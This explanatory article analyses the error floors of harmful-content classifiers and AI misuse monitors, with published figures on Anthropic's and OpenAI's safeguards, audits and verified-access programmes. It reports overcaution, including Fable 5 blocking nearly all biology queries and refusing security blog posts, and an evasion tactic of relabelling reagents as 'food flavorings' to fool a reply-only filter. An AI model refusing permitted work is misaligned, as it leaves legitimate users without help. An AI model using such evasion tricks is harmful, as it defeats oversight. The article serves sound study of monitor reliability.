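Deliberate changes are worse than random ones, so a Bayes error computed after random spreading can understate the harm that deliberate changes can do. If only harmful senders can change their values, and they do so after learning the rule, the lowest possible error is 12.5%. It is 25% if the worst change applies to both classes, as the robustness standard for images requires.

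For the CIFAR-10 photographs, Zhang and Sun calculated that no classifier could be both right and provably robust on more than 67.49% of images. The best method they cite reached 62.84% in 2023, up from 53.89% in 2017. These figures are consistent with a limit set by class overlap, but they don't prove that one exists. Zhang and Sun had to estimate the distribution of the photographs from samples, and a poor estimate can give a ceiling that a later classifier beats. Theisen and colleagues calculated Bayes errors for generated images, and classifiers beat those limits on real images.

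*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) uses a less strict standard, which lets a classifier change its answer for a small share of the allowed edits to an input. It proves that the highest possible accuracy rises as this share grows, and that the best rule gives each input the most common answer among its neighbours. This standard suits accidental variation, such as typing errors, but is less suitable for a person who can try many wordings and needs only one to work.

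Applying either result to messages also requires a permitted set, and text has no obvious equivalent of a small pixel change, since replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. If the set allows any wording, harmful senders can match the benign distribution exactly, so BC* is 1 and the worst-case miss rate is 1 − α. That floor is valid but uninformative, because it counts messages that would no longer get the sender anything harmful. A useful set would contain only wordings that still serve the sender's purpose, and to identify them the operator would have to find out what answers they produce and whether those answers help the sender.

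## What benchmarked and deployed classifiers show

Published error rates for real classifiers can't prove a floor, but they limit how high it could be for the kind of messages tested.

### A worked example from news comments

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, to find toxic comments in Civil Comments, a public collection from about 50 news websites. The table shows how the model classified 4,000 test comments.

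| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 196 | 120 | 316 |
| Non-toxic | 118 | 3,566 | 3,684 |

The false-alarm rate is 118/3,684, or 3.2%, and the miss rate is 120/316, or 38.0%. (The accuracy of 94% sounds better, but flagging nothing would have scored 92%.) Putting the two error rates into the earlier inequality between BC, α and β gives

BC ≤ √(0.032 × 0.620) + √(0.968 × 0.380) ≈ 0.75.

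The miss rate is fairly uncertain because it is estimated from only 316 toxic comments. At the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals, 3.8% for α and 43.4% for β, the upper bound on BC rises to 0.79. That is still low enough to reject a claimed BC of 0.85, which would imply that every monitor with a false-alarm rate of 3.2% misses at least 55% of toxic comments.

A different threshold would probably give a lower cap on BC. Dhara and Sheth report an AUROC of 0.937, which matches equal-variance Gaussian scores with means about 2.17 standard deviations apart. Such scores would give a miss rate of 37.7% at α = 3.2%, almost exactly what the model achieved, so the Gaussian assumption seems reasonable here. Under it, a threshold midway between the means would have false-alarm and miss rates of about 14% each, which would cap BC at 0.69.

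None of this suggests that 38% is close to the minimum. Dhara and Sheth trained the model with a single pass through 20,000 comments, as a baseline for studying explanations of its classifications. They describe the missed comments as indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. Some may be impossible to classify from the text alone, but people often recognise sarcasm in a single comment, so a better model might catch many of them.

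The cap of 0.75 also depends on the labels. Each comment has a toxicity score based on annotators' votes, and Dhara and Sheth counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. Different annotators would have moved some borderline comments across that threshold.

On another platform, the people, the topics and the definition of harm would all differ, and some senders would be trying to get past the filter. If another site's benign comments differed only slightly from those in Civil Comments, with a BC of 0.99 between them, and its toxic comments had the same distribution, the cap would rise from 0.75 to 0.83. An operator can't determine from the Civil Comments results whether its own traffic is even that similar.

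### Filters on live traffic

Deployed filters run on real traffic, but their operators know much less about what it contains than benchmark designers know about their test sets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has published unusually detailed results for its filters against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes the newer version, which has two stages. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations, scores every exchange while the chatbot is replying. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to the second stage, a separate language model that scores the prompt and reply together. The final verdict combines both scores.

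The previous version judged prompts and replies separately, and attackers exploited this. For example, they told the chatbot to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless to a classifier that hadn't read the prompt. When Anthropic tested a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together, attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the previous version. The new rate is about half the old one, but if the two designs were equally robust, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in four.

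Anthropic ran the two-stage system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it recorded verdicts without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls this the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper counts all queries. The flag rate is

π0·α + π1·(1 − β),

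so it is close to α only if correctly flagged harmful queries make up a small part of it. Traffic that is 99.95% benign isn't benign enough, because the other 0.05% could account for every flag and α could be zero. If only one query in 100,000 is harmful, then at most 2% of the flags are correct, and α is at least 0.049%. Either way, 0.05% is effectively an upper limit on α.

The flag rate also limits how many harmful queries the filter can catch. If 0.1% of queries were harmful, a filter that flags 0.05% of queries would miss at least half of the harmful ones, even if P0 and P1 didn't overlap. But we can't estimate the miss rate from the flag rate without knowing the prevalence.

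Anthropic tested robustness by paying people to look for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about such weapons. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as a method that gets more than five of the questions answered at least half as fully as an unguarded model would. No method got answers that full on all eight questions.

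The figure of one in 198,000 counts methods rather than messages, so it is not a miss rate, and one working method can get thousands of messages through. Many attempts may also have failed for reasons other than the filter, such as the chatbot's own refusal. The result also depends heavily on who is attacking. Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the programme found several with substantial effort and automated tools. Real misuse may involve less or more skill than this, and the tests don't measure how often each occurs.

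A test of the probe alone comes closer to providing both error rates. When the probe's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded in a set of roughly 7,000 saved exchanges. If these rates are taken as α and β, BC is at most 0.15, so ordinary conversations and these attacks overlap very little. But a virology student's questions may be very different from the average WildChat conversation, and the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

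### What the later figures measure

OpenAI also uses a two-stage misuse monitor, in which a fast classifier identifies the topic and a reasoning model then makes the verdict. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, that gives both error rates for the model and its safeguards together.

| Model with safeguards | Benign requests refused | Harmful requests not refused | Cap on BC |
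|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0% | 33.8% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.7% | 17.1% | 0.60 |

Astra missed about half as many harmful requests as Sol but refused nearly five times as many benign ones. If the scores behind these decisions were Gaussian with equal variances, the mean scores of harmful and benign requests would be 2.7 standard deviations apart for Sol and 2.6 for Astra. So the change looks more like a stricter threshold than better separation. This comparison is rough, since a 1% refusal rate is based on very few refusals unless the test was large. A miss here also isn't always a dangerous answer. SecureBio has noted that responses other than refusals can vary a lot in risk.

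Anthropic's later announcements mostly give intervention rates. Anthropic said at launch that its Fable 5 model hands requests to a less capable model in under 5% of sessions. This figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions, though a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took it for a false-positive rate of about 5% and reported far more blocks on legitimate prompts. It also counts sessions rather than queries. A filter that flagged each query independently with probability 0.05% would interrupt 4.9% of 100-query sessions, so the two percentages Anthropic has published for different systems can't be compared directly.

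Fable 5 originally blocked almost all biology queries. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut these blocks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and checked that it still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use requests. Without miss rates from before and after the update, we can't tell how much of the reduction came from better separation of harmful and harmless requests and how much from letting more harmful ones through.

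### Misses that nobody has counted

Operators can review the messages a monitor flags and count the false alarms. The harmful messages it misses are among those it passed, which are far more numerous and usually unlabeled. A monitor that misses 10% of harmful messages and one that misses 80% could therefore show equally few false alarms in such a review.

Some misses do come to light when users report them. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta in November, turn these reports into a limit. Let C be the number of items that the platform left up and later removed after a confirmed report, let T be the number of violating items the monitor correctly removed, and let δ be the share of C that weren't genuine misses. Then the monitor's miss rate is at least

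(1 − δ)C / (T + (1 − δ)C).

In their invented example, a platform makes 1,000,000 automatic removals and later confirms 140,000 reports. Even if every removal was correct and δ is zero, the miss rate is at least 12.3%. This lower bound holds regardless of who reports or how few people do, because unreported misses can only raise the true miss rate.

Appeals similarly give a lower bound on wrongful removals. If the platform reverses 47,000 of the million removals, at least 4.7% of removals were wrong, provided all the reversals were justified. That exceeds a declared error budget of 3%, and would still do so if up to 36% of the reversals were mistaken. The false-alarm rate α is different because it divides wrongful removals by the number of benign items on the platform. If there were a billion benign items, 47,000 wrongful removals would put α at 0.0047% or more.

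Both limits require each reversal or report to concern a different item, from the same period and policy area as the removals. The second review must also use the same evidence, policy and standard as the first. For the miss rate, T must also include violating items removed by every other route, such as account bans, because leaving some out makes the calculated minimum too high. Agarwal and colleagues tested none of this on real data.

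These minimums apply to one monitor's actual misses. They aren't floors in the sense used here, because of the requirement for the same evidence. If a reviewer with the same information correctly recognised an item as harmful, the information was probably sufficient, and a better monitor might have caught it. Items that became clear only with new context don't count, although those are the misses overlap is most likely to have caused.

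Reports are also less useful for chatbots than for social networks. Someone who gets dangerous instructions in a private conversation has no reason to report them, so C could be close to zero even if many harmful replies get through. Finding unreported misses requires sampling. A low count of reports is weak evidence of safety on any platform, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend describing it as "no contradiction detected".

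### What a random audit would cost

In the simplest audit, reviewers label a random sample of all messages, flagged or not, and count how many of the harmful ones the monitor passed. The precision of the estimated miss rate depends on the number of harmful messages in the sample. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers have to label about 1,000 messages to find each harmful one. The table gives the sample sizes needed when the miss rate is near 50%, where it is hardest to estimate.

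| Margin of error for β, in percentage points (95% confidence) | Harmful messages needed | Messages to label |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 96 | 96,000 |
| ±5 | 384 | 384,000 |
| ±2 | 2,401 | 2.4 million |

An operator who already knows how many flagged messages are harmful can label only the unflagged ones. With a miss rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about one unflagged message in 2,000 is harmful. Finding 96 of these harmful messages is enough to estimate the miss rate to within five percentage points, which takes about 190,000 labels instead of 384,000.

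Small audits can be falsely reassuring. If reviewers check 10,000 unflagged messages and find nothing harmful, up to 3 in 10,000 unflagged messages could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. If the monitor catches 7 harmful messages in every 10,000, it could be missing 30% of all harmful messages.

Sampling more heavily from unflagged messages with high scores would find misses faster. But the prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested gave very low scores to the attacks they missed, so an audit also needs a random sample of low-scoring messages, with each sampled message weighted by the inverse of its probability of selection.

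Labelling mistakes also distort an audit. If reviewers wrongly call one benign message in 1,000 harmful, a monitor with a true miss rate of 50% will appear to miss about 75%. Using a language model as the reviewer would make hundreds of thousands of labels affordable, but if it misses the same harmful messages as the monitor, the measured miss rate will be too low.

When harm depends on who is asking, reviewers also need to know something about the sender.

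### Verified access for security and biology users

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission, and they make many of the same requests as criminals. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. When it made Fable 5 available worldwide, it planned to block such requests until it had better ways of limiting them to trusted users. It also set a "safety margin", knowingly blocking some benign requests to catch more harmful ones.

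Verification programmes are meant to supply the missing context, which can lower the error floor if malicious users can't easily obtain the same credentials. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. The middle tier covers authorised attacks and exploit development, and only organisations can apply, with evidence such as professional accreditation or past test reports. The highest covers systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

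OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and tested its effect on Astra. Approval for the Daybreak Blue access level raised the completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for authorised attack exercises. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of cyber requests that went beyond the programme's purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI at first gave full access to Astra's security abilities only to a small group that protects critical infrastructure.

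These results are good evidence that approval removes most refusals for people who have it. They don't show how many malicious applicants would gain approval, which the miss rate depends on.

Legitimate users have complained about the default safeguards. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, said Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it had any connection to security, and another researcher said that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. These complaints show that false alarms happen, but they can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate because people whose requests go through rarely post about it. Anthropic later reported fewer false positives with Fable 5.1, although it kept a wide safety margin and the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model.

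Verification doesn't help people who are still waiting for it or don't qualify. Anthropic aims to review applications for the middle security tier within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. It also warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks. In biology, Fable 5 still redirected virology, toxicology and molecular design requests after the August update, which made it unsuitable for professional research. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme for life scientists, and OpenAI offers one to vetted organisations.

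How much these programmes reduce false alarms overall depends on how many legitimate users join. If half the legitimate users who want a proof-of-concept exploit had Daybreak Blue, and every task that Astra failed to complete counted as a refusal, the false-alarm rate for such requests would be 53%. If 90% had it, the rate would be 17%, and more than half of those refusals would still affect the 10% without access.
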